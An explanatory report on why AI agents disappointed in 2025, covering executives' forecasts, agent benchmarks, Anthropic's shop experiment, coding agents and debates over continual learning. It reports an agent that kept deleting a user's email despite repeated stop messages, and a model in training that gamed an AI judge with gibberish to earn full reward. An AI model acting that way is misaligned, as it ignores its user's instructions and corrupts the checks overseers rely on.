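# Unreliable AI agents in 2025 as evidence of capabilities missing from current methods

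## What was predicted for AI agents in 2025, and what they did

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with little human help. While a chatbot can recommend a restaurant, an agent should also be able to book a table on the restaurant's website. In January 2025, executives at several AI companies predicted that agents would begin to do real work within the year. Programmers did come to rely on them, but in most other work agents failed often, sometimes at chores that an office worker does without thinking.

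Some researchers took the unreliability of agents in 2025 as evidence that current methods of building AI models leave out abilities that a job requires, such as learning from a correction. They think it will take about a decade to supply those abilities. A rival view is that the unreliability was a stage in a fast-rising trend. A third is that the problem lay in deployment, meaning the software, data and habits of the organizations that agents had to fit into. All three views start from the same predictions and results, but people who argued about 2025 often meant different things by "agent".

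### Two senses of the word

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, reported that he could now use the word without defining it or rolling his eyes. On the same day, 18 September 2025, he posted a 1984 interview in which Steve Jobs described future computers as "agents" that would anticipate what a user wanted. Jobs thought the idea would start to mature by the early 1990s.

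Willison defines an agent as a large language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A person states the goal, and a surrounding program passes it to the model along with a list of available tools, such as a web search or a command line for running code. The model writes a request to use one of them. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next request based on everything so far. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or somebody stops it. A coding agent, for instance, writes software, runs it, reads the error message and rewrites the faulty lines.

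This definition sets no standard of competence. A system that takes forty steps and books the wrong hotel is still an agent.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a more demanding kind of agent to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. He said an agent should be thought of as "almost like an employee or an intern", so it can fairly be called an "employee-like agent". The test is whether a manager who has such a person on staff would ever prefer to give the work to the agent. Karpathy said nobody would yet, because the agents did not work well enough, and he expected fixing them to take about a decade.

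Willison's posts from the same week show that the verdict on 2025 depends on which of these senses is meant. In January he had predicted that agents would disappoint most of the people who were excited about them. On 16 October, in *Claude Skills are awesome, maybe a bigger deal than MCP* (2025), he wrote that he had been "entirely wrong" and that 2025 had been the year of agents, whichever definition one chose. He then heard Karpathy's interview. On 18 October, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), he kept his verdict for coding agents that run tools in a loop, but agreed that agents able to learn continually and replace a human worker were not arriving in 2025. He did not say how long those would take.

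So the claim that any definition would do lasted two days. By New Year's Eve, in *2025*, his review of the year, Willison (2025) was more careful. He called the January prediction "half right" because the all-purpose computer assistant of science fiction had not appeared, but systems that do useful work through many tool calls had. One person could consistently accept both "the year of agents" and "the decade of agents", and much of the public quarrel over 2025 comes from people who picked one slogan and took the other to deny it.

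### How the agents of 2025 learned

The leading companies all built their 2025 models in much the same way, which this report calls "current methods". Engineers train a large neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, to predict the next word in text that people have written. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The resulting model has broad knowledge but very little practice at pursuing goals.

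The practice comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training makes whatever led to rewarded results more likely. Karpathy, quoted by Willison, said that when laboratories did this with mathematics and coding puzzles that a computer could mark, the models developed strategies that look like reasoning. They broke problems into intermediate calculations and went back and forth until something worked. The method gave so much capability for the money that laboratories diverted to it computing power meant for the earlier stage of training, and Karpathy attributed most of the year's progress to it. Willison added that such reasoning is mainly useful for driving tools, because a model that reasons can plan several steps, check the results and revise the plan.

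Training of this kind works best on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly. Software fits well because a test suite passes or fails in seconds, but there is no such test for a letter to an unhappy client. Much work is similarly messy because its goals are unclear, some of the context isn't written down, other people are involved, or no automatic check exists.

Once training ends, the company fixes the weights and releases the model. From then on, the model can adapt only to what is in its current input, which researchers call in-context learning. One example is the feature that prompted Willison's post of 16 October, which the AI company Anthropic calls a "skill". A skill is a folder with a plain text file of instructions and sometimes ready-made scripts. At the start of a session, the software adds a short description of each skill to the model's input, using a few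 dozen tokens (words or parts of words) for each, and the model loads the full file if the task requires it. A firm can teach the model its brand guidelines this way in an afternoon, without changing its weights.

A model retains what it picks up in context only while the text stays in its input. Willison's *111 posts tagged “ai-agents”* reproduces an episode from February 2026 involving Summer Yue, a user of the personal-assistant software OpenClaw. Yue told the agent to suggest which emails to delete and to take no action until told. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the record of the session to make room, and the condensed version left out the instruction to wait. The agent began deleting mail, kept going despite several messages telling it to stop, and halted only after Yue had run to the computer.

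A human assistant given that instruction would still remember it the next morning, and after one such disaster would probably never need to be told again. Lasting improvement from experience on the job is called continual learning. The models of 2025 did not update their weights from such experience. One of the main disputes is how far notes, folders and longer inputs can substitute for continual learning.

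### What the companies predicted

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known prediction in the first days of January 2025. In *Reflections*, a blog post about the company's history, Altman (2025) wrote that "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and that they might "materially change the output of companies". He hedged the prediction with "We believe" and "may", and limited it to the first such agents. But in the sentence before it, he said OpenAI was confident that it knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A reader could easily take the two sentences together as a firmer promise about agents than Altman had made.

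Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, made a narrower prediction with more confidence. In an interview at Davos on 21 January, he said he thought 2025 was the year ChatGPT would go from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling out forms and getting restaurant reservations (Axios, *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says*, 2025). He said there was "no question" that OpenAI would be able to do that.

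Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, spoke at Davos in the same week. At a dinner on 20 January he predicted "virtual collaborators" that would operate, as TIME reported, "a lot like a co-worker". In an interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO expects major AI breakthrough, plans to launch "virtual collaborators"*, he described an assistant that writes code, tests it, deploys it to a trial system, talks to colleagues, drafts design documents and emails, and occasionally checks in with its user. This is an agent in the employee-like sense. Amodei suspected that a very strong version would come in 2025, perhaps in the first half, but added, "I'm not promising".

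Two months later, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said he expected AI to write 90 percent of code within three to six months, and possibly all or nearly all of it within twelve. He said programmers would still have to specify what the software was for, settle the overall design and judge whether it was secure. He was 70 or 80 percent confident that in two to four years models would be able to do anything a remote worker does on a computer, including tasks that take weeks or months.

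Marc Benioff, who runs Salesforce, a business-software company that sells agents, made the strongest prediction. He told Axios that the chief executives at Davos would be the last to manage "a workforce of only human beings".

Altman's prediction lost its hedges as it was retold. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) reported him as predicting that agents "will" join the workforce. By the end of the year, City AM's *2025 was set to be the year of AI agents* had him forecasting that they would completely upturn the workplace within twelve months. The claim that commentators marked as failed in December was therefore much stronger than the one Altman had published in January. His original wording was still a poor forecast, because a claim that something "may" happen is almost impossible to refute, but the part about the output of companies could be checked over the following year.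 Weil's forecast is easier to check, since anyone could ask the product to fill out a form.

Altman lowered the target before the end of 2025. In The Rundown AI's *The State of AI with Rowan Cheung*, the interviewer said that agent products still needed a lot of human oversight and asked when one would work for a week without any. Altman thought OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, was not far from doing so, but probably wouldn't manage it in 2025.

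### Agents at a computer screen

OpenAI followed up on Weil's promise two days later, on 23 January, by releasing Operator, an agent that used a web browser. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the underlying model, which combined the ability of an earlier model, GPT-4o, to interpret images with reasoning learned through reinforcement learning. It viewed the screen as an image and acted through the mouse and keyboard, so in principle it could operate any software a person could, without a special connection to it.

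Operator's success rate fell as the tasks got harder. On WebVoyager, a set of mostly simple errands on live websites such as Amazon and Google Maps, its model succeeded 87 percent of the time, according to OpenAI. It managed 58.1 percent on WebArena, which uses simulated sites for shopping and content management, with tasks such as finding a customer's details in a sales database. OSWorld (Xie, Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was harder still. Its 369 tasks require control of a whole desktop computer, often across several programs; The Decoder gives the example of combining PDF files from emails. Operator's model completed 38.1 percent of them. People manage over 70 percent, according to InfoQ (2025), which also noted that Operator had beaten the previous record, held by Anthropic's Claude.

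Even the best of these figures is low for a product that acts on a user's behalf. At 87 percent success, about one in eight simple errands goes wrong, and the user has to find out which ones.

In July OpenAI made Operator part of a broader product, ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) said it could handle complex tasks from start to finish, such as planning and buying the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four, or studying three competitors and making a slide deck. The published scores were mixed. Neowin's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT agent that can complete tasks using its own computer* reported that it scored 45.5 percent on SpreadsheetBench, a test of spreadsheet editing, compared with 20 percent for Microsoft's Copilot in Excel. On OpenAI's internal test of economically valuable office work, its output matched or beat people's in roughly half the cases.

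An even chance of matching a professional is impressive for a single document, but less so for a worker meant to be left unsupervised. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, gave an example that became a minor symbol of the year. ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes trying and failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website.

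This weakness in operating a computer did not last. On OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test, Anthropic reported 61.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. OpenAI reported 75 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, slightly above the human score of about 72. These scores are not exactly comparable with Operator's 38.1 because the test changed, but the gap was large at the start of 2025 and had closed about fourteen months later. However, OSWorld tasks are short and self-contained, and a script can check the results, so a model could master all of them and still do an employee's job poorly.

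### An office, a freelance market and a shop

Three other projects came closer to testing agents on jobs.

In *TheAgentCompany*, Xu, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) built a simulated software firm with its own file storage, code repository, project tracker and chat system, and used language models to play the other staff. They gave agents 175 tasks that the firm's programmers, project managers, accountants and personnel officers might do. The best agent in the first round of tests completed 24 percent; when the team added newer models in 2025, the best completed about 30 percent. Agents did better at programming than at administrative and financial tasks, which most people would find easier. In one odd failure, an agent that could not find the right colleague on the chat system gave another user that colleague's name.

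The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mazeika, Gatti, Menghini and colleagues, tested agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as product design, architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than eleven hours. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and human judges then compared its work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5 percent of the projects. Agents returned corrupt or incomplete files, and much of the work that did open was not of professional quality. Many of the projects required video, sound or three-dimensional models. Language models were weak at these for reasons that have little to do with persistence or memory, so a low score does not show which ability was missing.

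Of the three, Anthropic's shop was the least like a controlled test. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. The model searched for suppliers, set prices, answered customers on the office chat system and asked people to restock the shelves. It lost money. It sold metal cubes below cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a time told buyers to send payment to an account that did not exist. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made no sense when nearly all the customers were staff, the model agreed and announced a plan to end it, but was offering discounts again within days.

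Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the model for the job, but it thought many of the mistakes could readily be fixed with clearer instructions and better business software. In a second phase, which it described in December 2025, newer models with better tools mostly stopped losing money, though people could still talk them into bad deals. A failure that can be fixed with a proper inventory system is not good evidence of a missing capability.

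Successors to the experiment have also had problems. Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm under an AI manager, Mona, and Willison relayed the lab's account in May 2026. Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. To avoid spoilage, it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that called for fresh ones. The baristas displayed the strangest purchases on a shelf for customers. Mona successfully applied for an outdoor seating permit through the police's online service, but its first application included a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police returned it for revision. When Mona noticed an error, it often sent suppliers several emails with "EMERGENCY" in the subject line.

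The café is only one case, and people who run such experiments have an incentive to report the funny parts. But the episode with the eggs dates from the spring of 2026, when models could already operate a desktop computer about as well as a person. By contrast, *TheAgentCompany* and the *Remote Labor Index* tested models that their makers have since replaced several times. Their figures show what agents could do in 2025 and are no guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026.

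### Programming

Agents did break through in two areas, coding and search, according to Willison, who considered coding the much bigger breakthrough. Search agents could spend 15 minutes gathering material and return a detailed report, and coding agents produced code that people could run.

Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, as the second item in an announcement about something else. Willison came to regard the release as the most important event of the year in his field. By 2 December, Anthropic said the product had reached a billion dollars in run-rate revenue, which is what it would bring in over a year at its current pace. In February 2026 the company put the figure at over 2.5 billion, more than double what it had been at the start of January. OpenAI said that same month that more than a million developers had used Codex in the previous month or so.

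Revenue shows that people will pay for a tool, but not that it can work unsupervised. The evidence from programming was also mixed. A randomized trial in early 2025 found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down, and Karpathy got little help from coding agents on an unusual project of his own. Yet the length of programming task that agents could complete was rising steeply, and toward the end of the year many users noticed a change. *Link* (2026), a summary of Willison's talk at the PyCon US conference, reports his view that coding agents became good enough to use for real work in November 2025.

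The date of the threshold complicates everyone's account. Willison had already called coding agents good in October, so his standard must have risen once he saw what came next. Karpathy's interview came a month before the threshold, and most reviews of the year appeared so soon after it that their writers had little time to take it in. Willison said that its importance took a while to become clear.

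There are two explanations for why agents advanced first in programming, and they lead to different expectations about other work. The first is that code is the standard example of a verifiable task, so reinforcement learning had an unlimited supply of problems that could be marked automatically. If that is the main reason, progress should be slower in work where nobody can build an automatic marker. The second is that coding agents can do more than write code. Willison argued in his October post on skills that Claude Code is badly named, since an agent that can type commands into a computer can automate anything those commands can do. He imagined a data journalist's assistant built from just a folder of instructions. OpenAI made much the same case for Codex. On this view, coding is a route into other office work, and programmers' lead in 2025 would be temporary.

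The pattern surprised Amodei, among others. In February 2026 he told Patel that the underlying technology had advanced about as fast as he had expected, give or take a year or two, but that he might not have predicted that it would move toward code specifically.

### How the year looked from its end

Newport wrote the best-known negative assessment, published in the *New Yorker* in late December 2025 and followed by a shorter post on his own site in January 2026. He wrote that agents had failed to live up to their hype. Nothing equivalent to Claude Code or Codex had appeared for other kinds of work, and products such as ChatGPT Agent "fell laughably short" of taking over major parts of anyone's job. He concluded that "we actually don't know how to build the digital employees" that the companies had said would start arriving.

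The record supports Newport on jobs outside programming, but his account of programming is weaker. He presents Claude Code and Codex as achievements of previous years that gave the industry grounds for optimism at the start of 2025, but Claude Code first appeared that February. Coding agents therefore succeeded during the year he was judging, which makes 2025 look more like a year in which progress arrived in a single field than one in which it failed to spread.

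Newport also cites Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, who told him that the language models underneath these agents would never be capable of delivering what the companies had promised. Newport writes that Karpathy "implicitly agreed", but Karpathy's forecast was different. He complained of overprediction and proposed the phrase "Decade of the Agent", which implies that the agents will come, in about ten years and after a lot more work. Evidence against one of these forecasts may not count against the other.

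Reports from businesses were milder than Newport's. After a conference in December, Jeremy Kahn of Fortune (2025) had the impression that companies were substantially further along than a year before and were using agents in "limited, but important, capacities". City AM cited a McKinsey survey in which 62 percent of firms were experimenting with agents and nearly a quarter were scaling them up somewhere, though the share scaling them up did not exceed 10 percent in any single business function. Benioff said that agents had let him reduce his support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. If so, agents materially changed one company's workforce, but Benioff is not a neutral witness, because he is chief executive of Salesforce, which sells the agents. City AM judged that agents had often created work, because people had to override, audit and clean up after them.

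Altman's prediction was partly true in software and largely false elsewhere. Weil's "no question" about forms and reservations was premature, because agents in 2025 could often handle such tasks, but not reliably enough for most people to say they could do them.

### From a bad year to a long forecast

The step from "agents disappointed in 2025" to "agents will take a decade" is an inference, and it is easier to examine when set out in full:

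1. In 2025 agents failed at jobs. They could do many single tasks, but one could not hand them work as one would to an employee.
2. They failed because they lacked certain capabilities, continual learning among them.
3. Current methods do not supply these capabilities, and more scale and training of the same kind would not do so either.
4. Reliable employee-like agents are therefore about a decade away.

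There is strong evidence that agents failed at jobs outside programming, but the reason is much less certain. A shopkeeping model that sells below cost may be unable to learn from its losses, or it may have had no proper record of what the stock cost, and its takings would be the same in either case. The claim about current methods is harder still to settle from one year's results, because it concerns what those methods would do with more training. OSWorld scores rose, so a low score may not reflect a permanent limit. The estimate of a decade does not follow from the other three claims. A missing capability could take two years to build or thirty, and the figure of ten rests on Karpathy's judgment of how long such problems usually take.

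## The view that agents lacked capabilities current methods do not supply

Karpathy forecast a decade of work on agents even though he used Claude Code and Codex every day and found them extremely impressive. In the interview *Andrej Karpathy* (17 October 2025), Patel asked him what would take ten years, and he answered, "Actually making it work."

He said that agents were not intelligent enough, were not good enough at handling images, sound and video as well as text (multimodality), could not operate a computer properly, and had no continual learning. These gaps are of different kinds, so progress on one need not mean progress on the others. Operating a computer is a skill that engineers can test and train, while the lack of continual learning comes from the way companies build and release models. "Not enough intelligence" does little to narrow the problem down.

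Patel said he had no idea whether continual learning should take five, ten or fifty years, and asked why Karpathy had settled on a decade. Karpathy cited his experience rather than a calculation. He said he had spent about 15 years in AI, watching people make predictions and seeing how they turned out, and that the problems seemed tractable but difficult: "If I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me." According to Fortune (2025), he wrote after the interview that his timeline was five to ten times more pessimistic than many public predictions, but that ten years ought to count as "a very bullish timeline for AGI".

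Part of that experience was a failed project of his own. In OpenAI's early years, Karpathy worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages, the same job OpenAI gave Operator in 2025. The early agent pressed keys and clicked mostly at random, so it almost never earned the rewards it needed to learn. Karpathy now thinks the project came far too early, because such an agent needs a language model to understand the page. He says that researchers have tried to build complete agents too soon several times, and that some of the components they need may still be missing. His experience supports that caution, but it also shows that a problem that looks hopeless can quickly become manageable once a missing component is available.

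### Memory that ends with the session

Karpathy said that while he is awake, he builds up something like a context window of what has happened. During sleep the window is cleared, but some process distills part of it into the brain. He contrasted this with language models, which have no such phase and begin every session with an empty input and the same weights.

Patel put numbers on the difference between the two places where a model can hold information. One is the weights, which store what it learned in training. The other is the key-value cache, a set of intermediate results that the model keeps for each token of its current input so that it can refer back to them. His example was Llama 3, an open model from Meta, in the version with 70 billion weights. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. If each weight takes up 16 bits, the storage available per training token is:

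70 billion × 16 bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.07 bits per token

When the same model processes a prompt, its cache grows by about 320 kilobytes per token, or roughly 2.6 million bits, which is about 35 million times as much.

Karpathy broadly agreed. He called the knowledge in a model's weights a "hazy recollection", like that of a book read a year ago, and compared the current input to working memory. A model asked about a book will often give a roughly correct answer, but it will give a much better one if the user pastes in the relevant chapter.

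The ratio compares amounts of storage, not amounts learned, so it is easy to overread. A token is one choice from a vocabulary of around 100,000, which takes only about 17 bits to record. Nearly all of the 2.6 million bits must therefore hold what the model has worked out about the token from its weights and the surrounding text. The figure of 0.07 is also an average over a vast and repetitive body of text, and a model retains some passages far better than others. Patel only wondered aloud whether the number was relevant. But the comparison helps explain why many users have seen a model seem to catch on during a conversation and lose everything by the next one, since what it picked up was held in the cache, which doesn't last.

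As a remedy, Karpathy suggested that the model could review each session afterward, generate practice material from it and train on that material. The training might change only a small set of weights specific to each user, so each person would have a slightly different model.

The most specific obstacle to continual learning that Karpathy named is that models' outputs vary too little for the models to learn well from them. He said that ChatGPT has only about three jokes. If someone asks a model ten times for its thoughts on a chapter, each answer looks reasonable, but all ten are much the same. A model that trains on too much of this material gets worse, which researchers call "collapse". Karpathy did not insist that the problem was fundamental. He thought engineers could probably train models to vary their answers more, though it would be tricky to stop them from drifting into a language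 of their own. He also suspected that laboratories had not tried very hard, since most customers don't need variety.

Patel also raised the more optimistic possibility that continual learning could emerge as in-context learning did. Nobody programmed in-context learning into language models, which acquired it while learning to predict text. Laboratories might produce continual learning by running reinforcement learning across many sessions and rewarding the model for using what it had learned in earlier ones. The model might then learn on its own to keep good notes, or even to adjust its own weights.

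Karpathy was not persuaded. He replied that models always restart from the same state, and compared this with sleep. His reply describes the gap well but doesn't answer Patel's question, which was whether training could close it. A model that was good at taking notes would also restart from the same state each time, but it would then read its notes. Karpathy's answer works only if notes and very long inputs can't do what changes to the weights do. He believes this because people seem to need both, but he had also warned that analogies between models and brains are imperfect. Neither man cited an experiment that would settle the question.

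### One grade for a whole attempt

Karpathy's second complaint was about reinforcement learning. Suppose a model in training makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem, and a program that checks only the final answers finds that three are correct. Training then makes every step in those three attempts more likely, including any wrong turns the model took before it found the solution.

The whole attempt yields a single number, which the algorithm applies to every step. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw". A person who had solved the problem would review which parts had gone well and which had not, and would never need hundreds of tries.

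The method still works, because a useless step will turn up in failed attempts as well as successful ones, so its effects tend to cancel out over enough attempts. But each lesson takes a great deal of computing, and the amount rises with the length of the task. Karpathy described the problem as noise, and said that the earlier approach of imitating people was much worse.

An obvious improvement would be to grade each step. But no simple program can decide how much credit a half-finished solution deserves, so laboratories have tried using a second language model as a judge. Karpathy recalled a case in which the scores of the model being trained suddenly became perfect. The researchers read its solutions and found that they began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". The judge had never seen such a string in training, and happened to give it full marks.

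Engineers can train the judge to give this string no credit, but the model will find another that fools the judge. Karpathy thought such a judge might work for ten or twenty steps of training, but not for a thousand. He acknowledged that repeated patching might make the loopholes harder to find, and that the laboratories, which publish little, might already have done better.

This weakness matters most for tasks whose results no program can check. Such tasks need a judge, and a model in training will learn to exploit any judge it can fool. Karpathy expected researchers to find ways for models to review their own work, and guessed that it would take three, four or five major changes to the training algorithms. He had seen papers on the idea, but none that showed it working at the scale of a leading laboratory.

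### Code that looks like everyone else's

Shortly before the interview, Karpathy had released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that take a reader through every stage of building a small version of ChatGPT. He had tried using coding agents to help write it and, in a post that Willison quotes, called them "net unhelpful".

One of his examples concerned how nanochat trains its model on eight processors at once. Each processor uses its own share of the data to calculate how the weights should change (the "gradient"). The processors then have to combine their results so that their copies of the model stay identical. Most programmers who use PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks, leave this to a ready-made component called Distributed Data Parallel. Karpathy didn't need it and instead wrote a short routine inside the optimizer, the part of the program that updates the weights.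 The agents kept trying to make him use the standard component. They also added error handling for situations that his code did not need to handle, and called functions that PyTorch's developers had marked as out of date.

Karpathy's explanation was that the models remembered too many examples of how people usually write such programs. They did well when he wanted something conventional. He let them write much of a routine report, and they helped him rewrite one component in Rust, a programming language he was still learning. He had tests to compare the Rust code with a version he fully understood in another language. For most of nanochat he preferred autocomplete, which suggested the next few lines while he stayed in charge of the design.

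Many forecasts of very rapid progress assume that AI will soon take over AI research. Such research consists largely of writing code that nobody has written before, and Karpathy had found the agents to be bad at this. He told Patel that this was one reason his timelines were longer than other people's.

One programmer's month with one unusual project is limited evidence for this view. Part of the trouble was a conflict of style, since the standard component was unnecessary here but not wrong. The example also overlaps with the complaint about memory, because a human colleague might have chosen the same component but would have stopped after Karpathy explained himself once or twice. His report also covers only the tools of autumn 2025, and he changed his view in 2026.

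### The march of nines

Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving team from 2017 to 2022 and said that many of his intuitions come from there. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986. In about 2014, a friend took Karpathy around Palo Alto in a car built by what is now Waymo. The drive was perfect, and he thought the product was very close to ready. More than ten years later, he still did not consider self-driving finished, because the fleets were small and expensive and people supervised them from remote centers.

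Karpathy explains the delay as a "march of nines". A system that works 90 percent of the time has one nine, one that works 99 percent of the time has two, and one that works 99.9 percent of the time has three. Each added nine removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures and, in his experience, takes about as much work as the one before. He saw two or three nines added during his five years at Tesla.

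If a team needs two years to reach 90 percent reliability and another two for each additional nine, a product that customers will accept only at 99.999 percent is still eight years away when the demonstration already looks nearly complete. This is the closest Karpathy came to a reason for expecting delays on the scale of a decade. The length of the delay depends heavily on how many nines a job requires. Karpathy said the argument applies where failure is expensive, and he included serious software because one mistake could expose millions of people's personal data. One nine is enough for a dinner suggestion. Work with many steps needs more, since an error at any step can spoil the result.

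Patel objected that much of the decade spent on self-driving had gone into basic perception and common sense, which language models now provide from the start. He suggested that moving an agent into a new occupation might therefore be more like moving a working robot taxi to a new city, and added that another copy of a model costs far less than another car. Karpathy agreed about the cost but was less sure how much general understanding the models provided, since they still made so many mistakes.

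The assumption of equal effort per nine comes from one field. Even if it holds for agents, equal effort may not take equal time, because a company with ten times the staff and computing power may add a nine much sooner. The argument also doesn't require any capability to be missing, since agents could have every ability a job calls for and still take years to get from 90 percent reliability to 99.99. It therefore supports a long timeline, but not Karpathy's diagnosis of what is wrong with the models.

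### Patel's editors

Patel (2025) had made his own case four months earlier, in his essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast by tidying up transcripts, choosing clips to post and writing essays with him a passage at a time. He rated the models five out of ten.

These are useful test cases because they rule out several other explanations. The tasks are short and involve only text, so they don't require operating an awkward website or working through a large organization. Patel used them to argue against the idea that stodgy management was why big companies had failed to transform themselves with AI. However, Patel was the only judge, and he relied on his own taste.

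Patel concluded that the models' main weakness was that they didn't improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things, working out what his audience liked and thinking about their own mistakes. A model's user can only rewrite the instructions. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first wrong note and giving the next one a written account of what went wrong, which would never teach anyone to play, however good the accounts became.

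He did see models learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its first few paragraphs were bad, so he replaced them with his own. After about four, its suggestions improved because it had examples of what he wanted. It lost those examples when the session ended. Claude Code summarizes long sessions, as Yue's email agent did, and Patel found that it would then undo improvements he and the model had worked hard on, because the summary had left out the reason for them.

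Patel therefore rejected a claim by Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, that companies could automate white-collar work within five years by collecting data on each job, even if AI stopped improving. Patel thought that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear in that case.

The essay includes two forecasts with dates, each of which Patel considered an even bet:

- By 2028, AI will be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week. This includes finding receipts on different websites and emailing people for missing invoices.
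- By 2032, AI will learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person, in any white-collar work. A video editor, for instance, would understand Patel's preferences after six months as well as a human editor would.

Bricken and his colleague Sholto Douglas had told Patel that they expected agents to manage the taxes by the end of 2026. Patel doubted this for three reasons. First, an agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, which makes reinforcement learning slow. Second, unlike text, recorded computer use is not available in huge quantities for training. Third, even ideas that look simple afterwards take years to get right. He pointed out that two years had passed between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason in this way.

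Patel's date for learning on the job has less support. He saw no obvious way to add continual learning to existing models, but seven years seemed a long time to him, since OpenAI had only just released GPT-1 seven years earlier. Like Karpathy's decade, his estimate rests on a feeling about how much can happen in a given period, and he stressed that his uncertainty was very wide. In the longer term, he expected the value of models to jump once they could learn on the job, because copies doing different work could pool what they had learned, which human workers can't do.

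Two replies posted under the essay challenged the importance he gave to continual learning. One was by a co-author of *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, who saw a 50% chance of this kind of learning by the end of 2028. He imagined companies starting with a crude method, such as retraining a model every week and later every day on data from its work, and then replacing it with something better as AI sped up research.

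The other reply, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, was more damaging. Greenblatt thought that people learn at work mainly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could do the same. In his view, models were worse than people at judging their own work and needed more examples, but they were improving in both respects, so the gap was one of degree and more progress of the usual kind could close it. He also doubted that learning was what held agents back in most jobs. In software, agents could not yet match a person given three hours for a task, usually because they became confused or managed the work badly. He suspected that existing training methods would already solve Patel's problem with the podcast, but that nobody had yet turned them into an easy product.

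If Greenblatt is right about that, Patel's best example shows that the methods were adequate but a product was missing. However, Greenblatt did not demonstrate his claim, and he shared Patel's rough date of 2032 for dramatic change.

Patel later argued from the laboratories' own behavior, since they were spending heavily to train particular skills into their models before release. He wrote in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that this approach of training on verifiable results would be doomed if a system that learned like a person were close. But a company that doesn't know when such a system will arrive could sensibly fund both its development and the skill training, particularly if customers want the skills now.

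### Absent, in need of a new idea, or built on the wrong foundation

People who say that agents lacked a capability in 2025 may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the products of that year did not have it. A stronger claim is that more data, computing power and training of the present kind won't supply it without a new idea. The strongest is that researchers need to start from something other than a language model. Failures in 2025 are direct evidence only for the weakest claim.

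Karpathy held that agents lacked capabilities and that some of these needed new ideas, as his remarks on reinforcement learning show. But he did not think the approach was wrong. When Patel asked what AI would look like in ten years, Karpathy guessed that it would still be a giant neural network trained by gradient descent, with everything much bigger and many details changed.

Karpathy based this on his experience a few years earlier of rebuilding a 1989 program by Yann LeCun that recognized handwritten digits. When he added algorithmic improvements from the following 33 years, the error rate fell by half. To reduce it further, he needed ten times as much data and much longer training. He concluded that progress comes from improving everything at once, with no single advance dominating. He expected the decade to consist mostly of this sort of work, which is why he could call the problems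 tractable.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival laboratory, Safe Superintelligence, was more doubtful about the present course. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview by Patel, he predicted that current work would go some distance and then "peter out". He thought the missing capability was generalization, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations. He imagined two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practices for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever said that today's models resemble the first, only more so. He suspected that companies made this worse by choosing training tasks similar to the tests they wanted to score well on.

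Sutskever considered the thin reward signal that bothered Karpathy a lesser problem. He expected laboratories to adopt "value functions", which estimate during an attempt how well it is going, so that a model can learn from a mistake before the attempt ends, as a chess player can after losing a piece. But he thought value functions would only make training faster and would not fix poor generalization. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. He said he had ideas about the missing principle but could not discuss them, so outsiders can't assess this part of his case. He also has a commercial interest in it, because his company is pursuing a different technical approach.

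Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, made the strongest claim. The phrase "dead end", which many people attribute to him, comes from Patel's headline for their September 2025 interview. In that interview, *Richard Sutton*, he said that models without goals are "starting in the wrong place". He argued that to learn, a system must have a goal, act, and observe what happens. A language model learns what a person would say. When it is in use, it gets no signal about whether its reply was right, and its weights don't change when events differ from its predictions.

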